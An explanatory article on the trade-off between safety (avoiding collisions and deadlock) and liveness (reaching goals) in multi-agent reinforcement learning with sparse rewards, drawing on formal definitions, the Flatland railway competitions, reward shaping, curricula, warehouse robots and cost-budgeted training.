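# Balancing safety and liveness in multi-agent reinforcement learning with sparse rewards

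## What safety, liveness and sparse rewards mean for a team of learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots, drones or simulated trains, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of its surroundings and acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agents' behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The designer usually wants the agents to avoid certain states, especially collisions, and to get their job done. These goals can conflict, because a robot that never moves won't drive into anything but may not finish its job. Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, a survey of robots that share doorways, corridors and crossings, report that roboticists frequently see this conflict, with most robots ending up standing still for the sake of safety.

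The names for the two demands, safety and liveness, come from work on computer programs in the 1970s.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, studied programs in which several processes run side by side. Such programs can execute in too many different orders to test them all, so he wanted proofs, and he divided the properties to be proved into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In his worked example, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. The producer must never add a message to a full buffer, and the consumer must never take one from an empty buffer. These safety properties hold even if nobody uses the buffer, and Lamport's proof of them covers executions in which only one of the two processes ever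 gets a turn. A proof of liveness has to rule such executions out.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state for ever), and a property as a set of runs, namely those that meet the requirement. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ, and αβ for a finite beginning α followed by a continuation β. Then:

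- P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every finite α, there is some β such that αβ lies in P.

Avoiding collisions is a safety property because a collision happens at an identifiable step and nothing that follows can undo it. Arrival is a liveness property because no finite record of a robot's movements can rule out that it will still arrive, however long it has taken so far.

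Most requirements that people care about combine safety and liveness, such as "The robots do not collide before all of them have arrived, and all of them do arrive." Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained without it. For any property P, let C be the set of runs whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. C contains P, and it is a safety property because every run outside C has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. Let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside C. The runs in both C and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L, and if none is, every continuation is outside C and therefore in L.

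The theorem describes requirements and doesn't guarantee that any team can meet both the safety part and the liveness part at once. Liveness properties can also conflict with each other. Alpern and Schneider point out that liveness properties, unlike safety properties, are not closed under intersection. Suppose a charging bay has room for one robot. "Robot A eventually occupies the bay for good" is a liveness property, and so is the same sentence about robot B, but no run satisfies both. A team whose members have separate goals can have this conflict even without any safety rules.

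Safety and liveness also require different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no single step can break. A liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of moves left. An engineer can therefore check safety one action at a time, but a single action seldom shows whether the agents will reach their goal. This is probably why designers have many more ways to enforce safety than to enforce progress.

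### Deadlock and deadlines

"No agent is ever deadlocked" sounds like a demand for progress, but formally it is a safety property. A deadlock is a state in which agents block one another and none can move on. It begins at a definite step, and Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among their examples of safety. "Every agent eventually arrives" is liveness, and it asks for more. A team can avoid deadlock for ever and still fail to arrive because of livelock, in which agents keep moving without making progress, like two people in a corridor who both keep stepping to the same side. (A dead end is something else again, a state from which no safe action is left. A single robot can drive into one without any help.)

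The formal definition of liveness covers all sequences of states, including physically impossible ones, so "the robot eventually arrives" still counts as possible after the robot has broken into pieces. In a real environment, a wreck or a permanent deadlock makes arrival impossible. Engineers can therefore protect arrival to some extent with safety rules that forbid states from which the goal can't be reached, but these rules don't ensure that the agents set off.

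Deadlines cause a similar confusion. "Every agent arrives by step T" is a safety property, because a violation is visible as soon as step T has passed with an agent still on its way. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that responding eventually is a classical liveness property, while responding within a set time has many characteristics of safety. Learning agents are nearly always trained and tested in episodes of finite length, so a success rate over 500-step episodes measures "arrive by step 500". An agent that would have arrived at step 501 counts as a failure, just like one that would have circled forever. Success rates from experiments with different time limits are therefore hard to compare, and strictly speaking none of them can prove or refute liveness.

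Roboticists use "liveness" more loosely. Chandra and colleagues define it as robots continuously making progress towards their goals and stopping only once they get there. They mean that robots should arrive without getting stuck. Taken literally, their definition would describe a safety property, because a robot that paused at a doorway to let another through would violate it at a definite moment. They also note that in general multi-robot navigation, safety is often a hard constraint and liveness typically a soft one. Even before training, this ranking biases a design towards robots standing still.

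Learning algorithms work with numbers and seldom with properties that are simply true or false. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extended the distinction between safety and liveness to requirements that assign each run a value, such as a cost. In reinforcement learning, the value is a sum of rewards, and the usual setting is a game.

### The Markov game

In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed a model for several learners at once. The usual model of the time had a single learner and treated everyone else as a fixed part of the environment. A Markov game has a set of states and, for each of its k agents, a set of actions. At every step each agent picks an action, and the current state together with all k actions determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent i also has a reward function,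 which depends on the state and on everybody's actions, and it tries to maximise the expected value of its discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward worth less the later it comes. Littman interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move. He points out that without discounting, some games have no optimal strategy, because often "it is best to postpone risky actions indefinitely". This is effectively a failure of liveness, and discounting counters it by reducing the value of rewards that are delayed.

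Littman's experiments contain another sort of standstill. Two players compete for a ball on a four-by-five grid, and a player who tries to enter the other's square loses the ball and stays put. A defender who knows what the attacker will do can block it forever, so the attacker must sometimes choose at random. Littman trained some players with Q-learning, a single-agent method that produces deterministic policies (fixed rules for choosing actions). These players never scored against opponents trained specifically to beat them. Although this game is competitive, cooperative robots can also get stuck if their fixed rules happen to make them block each other.

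Agents rarely see the whole state. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes the standard model of a cooperative team with this limitation, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Each agent receives only its own local observations, and the whole team shares one reward. An agent generally does best to act on its observation history, and a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. This matters for livelock because an agent without memory cannot tell its first step aside from its fiftieth. Amato adds that a model typically uses either a finite horizon or a discount. With a finite horizon, the discount factor γ can equal 1, and arriving at the last permitted step then earns as much as arriving early.

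Most methods for cooperative teams rely on centralised training with decentralised execution. During training the algorithm may use any available information, including the full state and the other agents' policies. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach to cooperative problems and gives its usual form. Agent i draws its action from πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), where oᵢ is its own observation, while a critic estimates how good a situation is by computing Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) from the full state and all the agents' actions. The critic is not used during execution. If it learned during training that two robots tend to meet behind a certain corner, the robots cannot consult it when they next approach that corner, and each can rely only on what its own policy learned. According to Amato, nobody has formally defined centralised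 training with decentralised execution, and he includes any method that uses information or coordination during learning that the agents will lack during execution.

### Sparse rewards

A sparse reward is zero except when the agents reach a goal or subgoal. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) uses the simplest version, which is 1 in the goal state and 0 otherwise. As that paper explains, a designer can specify this reward with no knowledge beyond the task itself. For example, the designer doesn't have to guess how much reward to give for each metre of progress. However, the learning algorithm gets no information about the goal until the agents first reach it by accident.

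In a team, several agents may have to find a reward by chance together. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) includes a task in which rovers look for points of interest. A point counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it at the same time, and the team receives its reward only at the end of the episode. A rover that waits alone at the right place earns as little as one that never left the start. When the team does earn a reward, every rover receives the same amount, and the algorithm still has to work out whose actions produced it.

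Sparse rewards make liveness harder to learn than safety. Early in training the agents move more or less at random, so they collide often, and the immediate penalties give the algorithm plenty of evidence about what to avoid. They rarely reach their destinations, so it has hardly any evidence about what to seek.

### Teams of unlike members

A team is heterogeneous if its members differ in dynamics, sensors, roles, rewards or constraints. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these differences into five kinds, according to the part of the game in which they appear. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

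| Kind | What differs between two agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What they perceive of the same state | A drone sees over a wall that blocks a ground robot's view |
| Response transition | How the surroundings and everyone's actions change the agent's own state | Wind pushes the drone about and leaves the ground robot alone |
| Effect transition | How the agent's state and actions change everything else | A parked truck closes a corridor that a parked drone leaves open |
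| Objective | The reward function | One agent earns its reward for speed, another for coverage |
| Policy | What they do given the same observation | Of two identical robots, one has learned to give way |

Under these definitions, two agents are heterogeneous if their functions differ in even one state, so almost any physical team qualifies. Hu and colleagues therefore also measure how much two agents differ, by averaging the distance between their functions over situations that come up in training. In a task with two groups of two agents, the overall distance was much smaller within groups than between them, and it grew as the researchers added further kinds of difference. Their model contains rewards but no separate safety costs. If a drone must keep two metres away from people and a ground robot half a metre, that difference affects the classification only if someone has written it into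 the rewards.

Agents in a team with one common reward can still belong to different structural types, as Wang and Lawry (2026) show in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*. They assign two agents to the same type if swapping them, and relabelling states, actions and observations to match, leaves the value of every decentralised policy unchanged apart from that relabelling. Two agents of the same type may still behave differently under a particular policy, perhaps because they have divided the work between them.

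Two identical robots that reach a narrow doorway at the same time have the same incentives and the same information. Chandra and colleagues warn that unless something breaks the symmetry, the robots can deadlock or move back and forth endlessly.

### An illustration: when standing still pays

The following numbers are invented and come from no experiment. An agent earns 1 on arrival, which takes 50 steps, and γ is 0.99. Seen from the start, arrival is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. On the way the agent may collide with something. The designer multiplies unsafe events by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from the reward, and over the whole trip, discounted to the start, this comes to an expected penalty of 0.05. Standing still earns 0. If p is the probability of arriving, then moving is worth

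0.605p − 0.05

and beats standing still only if p exceeds 0.05 / 0.605, about 8%. A competent agent clears that threshold with ease. A beginner that wanders at random through a large maze may arrive once in a thousand attempts, and for such a beginner standing still is the better choice. As the algorithm picks up on this, the agent moves less, arrivals become rarer still, and p has no occasion to improve. The algorithm has made no error. Standing still pays until the agent has learned to navigate, and it has stopped practising.

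Suppose a slower teammate needs 150 steps. Its arrival is worth 0.99¹⁵⁰, about 0.221, and with the same expected penalty its threshold is about 23%. If each agent has a 15% chance of arriving, the fast one should go and the slow one should stay, although both face the same penalty weight. To bring the slow agent's threshold down to 8%, the designer would have to cut its expected penalty to about 0.018, little more than a third of its original value, and collisions that involve the slow agent would be penalized correspondingly less. These figures assume that both agents have the same expected penalty, but the slow agent spends three times as long on the road. If both run the same risk at every step, the slow agent's expected penalty rises to about 0.099 and its threshold to about 45%.

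A discount factor closer to 1 would narrow the gap. With γ at 0.999 and the original penalty of 0.05 for both, the thresholds are about 5% and 6%. But a hundred-step delay then reduces the reward by only about a tenth, so agents gain little by setting off now. A low discount factor can make discounted return rank policies differently from liveness. With γ at 0.99, a reckless route that succeeds 40% of the time in 50 steps is worth 0.242 before penalties, and a careful route that always succeeds in 150 steps is worth 0.221. The reckless route has the higher return, even though the careful route is better for liveness.

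The sparse team reward further weakens each agent's incentive to move. If four of the fast agents earn their reward only when all four arrive, and each arrives independently 30% of the time, they earn it in 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of episodes. An agent on its own with a 30% chance of arriving should move, because its expected reward of 0.3 × 0.605, or about 0.18, exceeds its expected penalty. In the team, its expected reward falls to about 0.005, a tenth of that penalty. Each of the four would have to arrive about 54% of the time before moving was worthwhile.

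One remedy is to penalize standing still. In *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (2025), an agent incurs a penalty between 0 and 1 for remaining in a cell other than its goal, and it earns a bonus that grows as it gets closer to the goal. The paper calls this reward sparse, although these additions give an agent some signal at nearly every step. Such a penalty can easily be too large. In the example above, with a penalty of 0.002 for each idle step, a motionless agent would lose about 0.079 over 50 steps, more than the expected collision penalty of 0.05. The agent would then do better to move and risk a collision even if it had no chance of reaching its goal.

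A designer can set the balance in four places. The first is the reward, where the designer can change the penalty weight or add small rewards for progress (reward shaping). The second is a separate constraint that takes safety out of the reward, for example a cost budget that limits the expected sum of safety costs over an episode. The third is a filter that checks each agent's proposed action and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. A shield is such a filter computed from a formal model and specification. Finally, the designer can replace the objective itself, so that the agents maximise the probability of reaching the goal without failing first. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express this requirement exactly.

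## Trains that are rewarded only on arrival

Flatland is a simulated railway in which designers have tried to balance safety and liveness largely through the reward. The Swiss Federal Railways, which handle more than 10,000 train runs a day, developed it with the competition platform AIcrowd to find better ways to reschedule trains after a disruption. The simulator doesn't allow crashes, so the remaining danger is deadlock, which a train can always avoid by never leaving the station.

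### The railway

*Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) describes a rectangular grid in which some cells contain track. Each cell has room for one train. A train has at most two ways out of a cell, and usually only one. At each time step, every train takes one of five actions: go forward, turn left, turn right, stop, or carry on as before. The simulator carries out a move only if the track permits it and no other train will occupy the next cell. A train whose way is blocked waits.

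Trains cannot reverse on the spot. If two of them enter a stretch of single track from opposite ends, they meet and block each other for the rest of the episode. This deadlock also closes the track to all other trains. Trains that queue behind the pair may then block further switches. Laurent, Watson and colleagues (2021) call this a domino effect in *Flatland Competition 2020*. To prevent the deadlock, one of the two trains has to stop or turn off before it enters the shared stretch. A train therefore makes a few irreversible decisions among many that hardly matter.

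Breakdowns make these decisions harder. In the 2020 competition, a train had up to a 1 in 250 chance of breaking down at each step, and it then stood still for 20 to 50 steps. A breakdown can cause a deadlock even when the original timetable had none, by changing the order in which trains reach the single track.

Each train receives −1 for every step until it arrives, whether it is moving, waiting or still off the grid. After that it receives 0, and if all trains arrive, each gets an extra 1. A train thus has a non-zero reward at nearly every step, but a constant contains no information about where to go. If the episode can last t_max steps and the train arrives at step T, its total (leaving out the extra 1) is

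−T = −t_max + (t_max − T)

This reward is equivalent to a fixed penalty plus a single bonus on arrival, which is larger the earlier the train arrives, so Laurent and colleagues call it sparse. Under the original reward, a train that deadlocks and a train that never departs both receive −t_max, so trains have no reason to avoid departing unless a designer adds a penalty for deadlock.

### Planners and learners in 2020

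In their first experiments, with five trains on a 25-by-25 grid, Mohanty and colleagues found that most learned policies brought between 71% and 86% of trains to their destinations. The best result came from an algorithm that took a quarter of its training data from a planner's solutions and the rest from its own attempts. The planner's solutions contain arrivals from the beginning, so the algorithm doesn't have to find the first one by accident. The same algorithm trained on the planner's solutions alone reached only 10%.

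The competition used much larger railways. Teams had eight hours to solve as many environments as they could, with more and more trains, and the organisers stopped a run early if fewer than a quarter of the trains arrived in a test. In each environment, a train that arrived after a quarter of the permitted time contributed 0.75 and a train that never arrived contributed 0. The score was the average over the trains, summed over all environments. Laurent and colleagues compare four of the entries:

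| Team | Approach | Score | Trains that arrived | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Planning | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | Learning | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 |
| Netcetera | Learning | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | Learning | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 |

The percentages cover different sets of environments. JBR_HSE had a lower arrival rate than Netcetera partly because it got through about a hundred more environments, and the later ones were harder.

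The winning planner put the trains in order of priority and gave each in turn the shortest path that avoided the paths already planned. After a breakdown, its basic version made all trains keep to the planned order at every location, even if they had to wait. This guarantees that every train arrives in finite time. The remaining move with the earliest planned time never has to wait for another, so once any breakdown is over, the number of remaining moves goes down. However, some trains wait for a turn that no longer matters. When the team replanned the affected trains instead, its score rose from 289.1 to 291.9. It rose to 297.5 when the team also planned paths for only some of the trains at the start and added the rest later, which kept the network from filling up at once.

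None of the learning teams had such a guarantee. They relied on extra rewards and on hand-written rules. JBR_HSE gave each train

0.01 × (cells of progress) − 5 × (in deadlock) + 10 × (arrived)

and trained a separate classifier to predict whether a train would reach its destination. A train could depart only if the predicted probability exceeded 0.92, a threshold that the team lowered as the episode went on. If every failure is a deadlock and costs the train 5 once, departing is worth more than staying as soon as the chance of arrival exceeds one third. A much higher threshold still makes sense, because a stuck train also blocks others and its own reward doesn't include that cost. Lowering the threshold later gives the remaining trains a chance to leave.

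Netcetera made arrival the only positive reward. It penalized deadlock most heavily and gave smaller penalties for unwanted stops, for leaving the shortest path and for ignoring the priorities that a central procedure assigned to trains in conflict. The team judged its solution too "cautious" for very large networks, where more trains should have been running at once. MARMot-Lab-NUS added traffic lights that let only one train at a time into a cluster of junctions, and considered them its most effective component.

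Laurent and colleagues describe two ways extra rewards could go wrong. If the penalties were too strict, trains could learn never to enter the grid. If the reward for a subgoal was too large, trains could exploit it and never reach their targets. They don't give an example of the second failure, but a train that earned points for passing a certain switch could circle forever, because every cell in the competition's networks lay on a loop. The first failure sacrifices liveness for safety, while the second may protect neither, since a circling train can still block others.

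### Trains of different speeds

In the next version, Flatland3, trains run at different speeds. A train with a speed of 0.25 takes four steps to cross a cell, while the fastest trains take one. Each train also has an earliest departure time and a latest arrival time. It receives 0 if it arrives on time and loses 1 for each step of delay. If it never arrives, it also loses 1 for each cell between it and its target. In the 2021 competition, the best learning entry scored 27.9 and the best planner, again by An_Old_Driver, scored 141.0.

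In *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later reached 125.3 with a learned policy, which would have put them between the second and third planners. Their policy receives a tree of the routes open to each train. Each branch records details such as the number of oncoming trains, the slowest speed among the trains seen there and the distance to a possible conflict. Earlier teams had flattened this tree into a list of numbers and usually looked only three branchings ahead. Jiang and colleagues used a neural network that preserves the tree's structure. They also rewrote the tree-building program, making it 20 times faster, which allowed depths of more than ten. Further layers combine the observations of all trains, so control is centralised during execution as well as training. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm.

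The increase in score from 27.9 to 125.3 looks larger than the improvement on any one railway. The test had 15 stages of ten environments each, and a team could continue only if at least a quarter of its trains arrived. No earlier learning-based entry got beyond the fourth stage, so none could score more than 40. Jiang and colleagues' policy scored 37.6 on those four stages, and the other 87.7 points came from stages its predecessors never reached.

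A policy can score well even when most trains don't arrive. On the largest railway, with 425 trains, the learned policy scored 0.72 out of 1 although only 39% of the trains reached their targets. Over the whole test, 66.4% of its trains arrived, compared with 88.0% for the best planner. The third-placed planner scored lower than the learned policy but had a higher arrival rate, 76.9%, so it would rank above the policy if liveness were the main concern.

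Jiang and colleagues also measured how a deadlock penalty affects departures. In the first phase of training, with 50 trains, they combined the original reward with a bonus for arrivals (weight 5) and a penalty for deadlocks (weight 2.5). In the second phase, they trained the resulting policy for five days, dropping the original reward and adding a bonus for departures (weight 1).

| | First phase | Second phase |
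|---|---|---|
| Departed | 79.0% | 99.2% |
| Arrived | 70.0% | 86.2% |
| Departed but did not arrive | 9.0% | 13.0% |
| Score | 0.859 | 0.920 |

The second-to-last row is calculated from the two above it. In the first phase, 21% of the trains never left, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the deadlock penalty. In the second phase, 20 more trains in every hundred departed, of which about 16 more arrived and four did not. Because the reward for an arrival was twice the size of the penalty for a deadlock, the second policy was almost certainly better even under the first phase's reward. Trains therefore probably stayed put in the first phase because learning settled on standing still too early, as in the standstill calculation, and not because the reward weights made staying put the best policy. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the departure bonus, because the second phase also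 involved more training and no longer used the original reward.

Fast and slow trains used the same policy, which took speed as an input. All trains also shared one reward, so the team could gain when a slow train waited for a fast one. Jiang and colleagues observed slow trains making way and fast ones overtaking, but they don't report arrival rates by speed, so it is unknown whether this made slow trains arrive less often. For 80 trains or more, they cut the departure bonus to a tenth and brought back the original reward. They also needed separate policies for different problem sizes. In a 50-train test, the policy trained for 200 trains brought only 56% of trains to their targets, compared with 86% for the specialised policy.

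### Shaping the reward without changing the goal

The departure bonus is an assistance reward, an extra reward for an intermediate event that the designer considers useful. Agents keep the bonus whatever happens next, so it can change which policy is best. A large enough bonus would make it worthwhile to send out a train that is certain to end in deadlock.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. As Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, recount, Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999. The designer chooses a potential function Φ that assigns a number to every state, for example a higher number the closer a train is to its station. When the state changes from s to s′, the agent receives, on top of its normal reward,

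F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps the discounted extra payments add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every term in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the designer sets Φ to 0 wherever an episode ends, including when time runs out, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions cannot change this amount, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant and the best policy stays the best.

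The argument extends to several agents with separate rewards. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can increase its own return by changing only its own policy. Suppose each agent i has its own potential Φᵢ. For any fixed policies of the others, shaping shifts all of agent i's possible returns by the same amount, −Φᵢ(s₀). Shaping therefore doesn't affect which changes of policy would increase an agent's return, so the equilibria stay the same.

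JBR_HSE's reward for progress is close to potential-based shaping, with Φ equal to −0.01 times the distance to the station. However, it lacks the final adjustment that makes the total shaping reward the same whether a train arrives or stops halfway, so a train that got stuck kept its reward for the distance it had covered. At 0.01 per cell, compared with 10 for arriving, this probably made little difference. Potential-based shaping also removes any gain from going round in circles.

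The guarantee means that shaping preserves the designer's original trade-off between safety penalties and arrival. If the penalties are so high that staying at home is the best policy, potential-based shaping cannot change that. If there are several equilibria and all trains stay at home in one of them, it remains an equilibrium, although shaping may make the agents less likely to learn it. The guarantee also does not cover behavior during training, when agents that move more will usually have more safety problems.

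### Curricula and exploration bonuses

A curriculum keeps the reward the same but starts training on easy tasks, in which agents often succeed by chance, before moving to harder ones. Netcetera trained on simple railways first, and Jiang and colleagues started with 50 trains and moved up to 80, 100 and 200. In 80-train environments, the policy trained on 50 trains got about half the trains to their targets, and further training with 80 trains raised that share to between 63% and 74%.

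*CCL* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of tasks for teams that receive 1 when every agent is at its goal and 0 otherwise. The first tasks place the goals very near the agents. An evolutionary algorithm then recombines and alters tasks, sometimes moving the goals of only some agents, and is meant to favour those that the team solves about half the time. (The fitness formula as printed is lowest at a success rate of one half, probably because of a sign error.) Old tasks stay in circulation so that agents don't forget them. In five simulated tasks with two or four agents, the standard multi-agent version of PPO succeeded less than 1% of the time in four and about 2% in the fifth. With the curriculum, it succeeded 95% to 99% of the time. An earlier curriculum method achieved 90% to 95%, so most of the gain comes from having a good curriculum at all.

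Lin and colleagues didn't measure safety. A curriculum determines when agents face danger, though it doesn't change the final objective. If the early tasks are short trips with few encounters, agents may learn to move before they learn to avoid deadlock, which would make them less likely to stand still. But they may also learn habits that become dangerous in traffic.

Exploration bonuses reward agents for reaching states that are new to them. The simplest bonuses are based on visit counts and shrink with each visit to a state, while others use a neural network's prediction error to measure novelty. Unlike potential-based shaping, these bonuses aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. They can also conflict with safety, since agents get the same bonus for reaching a new kind of deadlock as for finding a new route. Counting visits becomes less useful in large teams, because the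 number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, so almost every state is new.

### Subgoals that earn nothing

How often a task gives rewards is a poor guide to how hard it is. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small maze with 101 possible transitions, three of which led to the exit and earned a reward. They then removed up to four unrewarded transitions. This increased the share of transitions with a reward, but agents moving at random found the exit less often because the removed transitions had helped them reach it.

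Molinghen and Lenaerts argue that the location of rewards matters more. They represent a task as a network of states and define a bottleneck as a smallest set of transitions whose removal would cut the start off from the goal. If no transition in a bottleneck earns more than the usual reward, the bottleneck has "zero-incentive dynamics". Agents must pass through it to succeed but have no immediate reason to do so. In Flatland, every bottleneck before the final arrival has zero-incentive dynamics. A train that waits in a siding while another passes receives the same −1 as a train that blocks the line.

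Molinghen and Lenaerts ran their experiments in a grid world where coloured laser beams bar the way to the exit. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can cross, but it dies if it enters a beam of another colour. The reward is −1 for a death, which ends the episode, +1 for each agent that exits, and 0 for crossing a beam. On a map with four agents and three lasers, the researchers trained five algorithms for four million steps. Two of these were designed to discover subgoals, but they did no better than a simple method without that ability. When the researchers added potential-based rewards for crossing the lasers, all five learned to bring every agent to the exit. On a smaller map, they delayed these rewards by up to four steps. The number of rewards stayed the same, but the policies got worse as the delay grew.

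Several remedies fail because the subgoals are unrewarded. One of the two subgoal methods looks for states with a high expected return, but before the first success the states beyond a laser have no higher return than those in front of it. Other methods compare successful episodes with failed ones, but there are no successful ones yet. An exploration bonus may get agents across the first laser, but it fades with repetition, and the agents may forget how to cross before they learn the next step. Shaping and assistance rewards work if the designer already knows which subgoals matter.

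Curricula may be the exception. One of Lin and colleagues' tasks involves using a ramp, which probably earns no reward in itself. Their method solved this task 98% of the time, but two of the other curriculum methods stayed below 10%, so a curriculum has to include suitable intermediate tasks.

### Warehouse robots and policies that repeat themselves

Warehouse robots can reverse, so two that meet head-on in a narrow aisle need not stay stuck. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Müller (2025) trained teams of four robots on grids with single-lane aisles. A robot received 0.5 when it first reached its goal, another 1 when all robots were at their goals at the same time, and −1 for each collision. The second reward gives a robot that has already reached its goal a reason to move aside for others and then return.

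Müller compared two learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, with two planners. One planner searches through the joint moves of all robots, of which there are up to 625 per step for four robots with five actions each. The other, conflict-based search, plans each path separately and then resolves the conflicts. The table gives the share of 100 random start and goal configurations that each method solved within the limits:

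| Layout | Joint search | Conflict-based search | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of shelves | 100% | 83% | 96% | 90% |
| Blocks, aisles closed at one end | 23% | 33% | 100% | 88% |
| Diagonal "fishbone" aisles | 44% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Production hall | 34% | 77% | 97% | 93% |

The learned policies clearly did better in the cramped layouts. But the planners had only one minute per configuration, while the learners' training time wasn't counted, so the planners' failures mostly reflect slow computation. When the planners succeeded, their solutions were usually a little shorter. It's also unclear how safe the learned policies were on their own. Müller mentions a mask that excludes actions leading to collisions when describing the experiments in general, but says of this comparison that the models used no custom masking.

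In a more realistic simulation of a production hall, Müller again found vehicles that stood still. Each vehicle received a reward of 1 for a delivery, 0.1 for picking up or placing an item, and −1 for a collision. To discourage idleness, it also lost 0.01 per step for every processing station that wasn't working. Many of the training settings still produced vehicles that stayed put to avoid collisions, with an average reward of around −20, which equals the penalty for two idle stations over 1,000 steps. The best setting in this search reached −16.9, only slightly better than standing still, and the worst reached −26.7, which was worse than standing still.

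Better planners than Müller's exist. In *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025) tested a leading one, lacam3, which solved nearly all their problems within 30 seconds, including some with 128 robots in a dense warehouse. They also combined a similar search with a neural network that suggests moves. The network learned by imitating lacam3's solutions, not by reinforcement, so its training involved no sparse reward. It still had a related weakness, because a robot that always takes the network's highest-rated move may go back and forth between two cells forever. Choosing moves at random in proportion to their ratings breaks such loops but leads to worse routes.

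Jain and colleagues kept the deterministic choice and added a check for repetition. A separate procedure turns the network's preferences into collision-free moves. The search then checks the last few steps, typically fewer than three. If a robot is away from its goal, in the same cell as before and with the same neighbours around it, the search returns to the earlier state. There it ignores the network's preferences for that robot and favours whichever move brings the robot closest to its goal. The check catches robots that are stuck and robots that oscillate.

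The combined method is complete, meaning it finds a solution whenever one exists, because the underlying search would eventually try every possible arrangement of robots. Jain and colleagues prove that the check for repetition doesn't interfere with this. On small, crowded maps, the method found routes with a lower total travel time than lacam3 in the same 30 seconds, and removing the check made the routes worse. On large, open maps, the two methods performed about equally well. The guarantee of arrival holds only if a central planner knows every robot's position and the robots carry out each move on time. If a robot broke down, as trains do in Flatland, the planner would have to search again.

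## Simulated robots trained under a cost budget

The teams that trained agents for Flatland had to guess how heavily to penalize a deadlock, and too heavy a penalty could keep trains in the station. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead states a limit, such as one collision per thousand trips, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training. Stating a limit is often easier than deciding how many arrivals a collision is worth. Researchers have tried this method mainly on simulated robots, often with different agents controlling different legs or joints of a single body.

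### Budgets and multipliers

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, modelled the problem as a constrained Markov game. All agents share one reward, and each agent also incurs costs, for example 1 for every step it spends too close to a wall. A cost depends on the state and on the agent's own action. Write J(π) for the expected discounted return of the joint policy π, Cᵢ(π) for agent i's expected discounted cost and dᵢ for its budget. The task is then to

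maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every agent i.

An agent can have several costs, each with its own budget, so this model can represent a drone that must keep further from people than a ground robot does.

A budget of this kind limits an average over all runs, so no single run can violate it, and it is therefore not a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. Discounting weakens it further. With γ at 0.99, an accident at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of an accident at the start.

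The usual way to handle a budget is the Lagrangian method. For a single cost C with budget d, it replaces the constrained problem with

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

If π exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and the expression falls without limit as λ grows. If π stays within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the minimum is J(π), which λ = 0 attains. The outer maximisation therefore picks the policy with the highest return among those within budget. The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating

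λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the team is over budget and falls while it is under.

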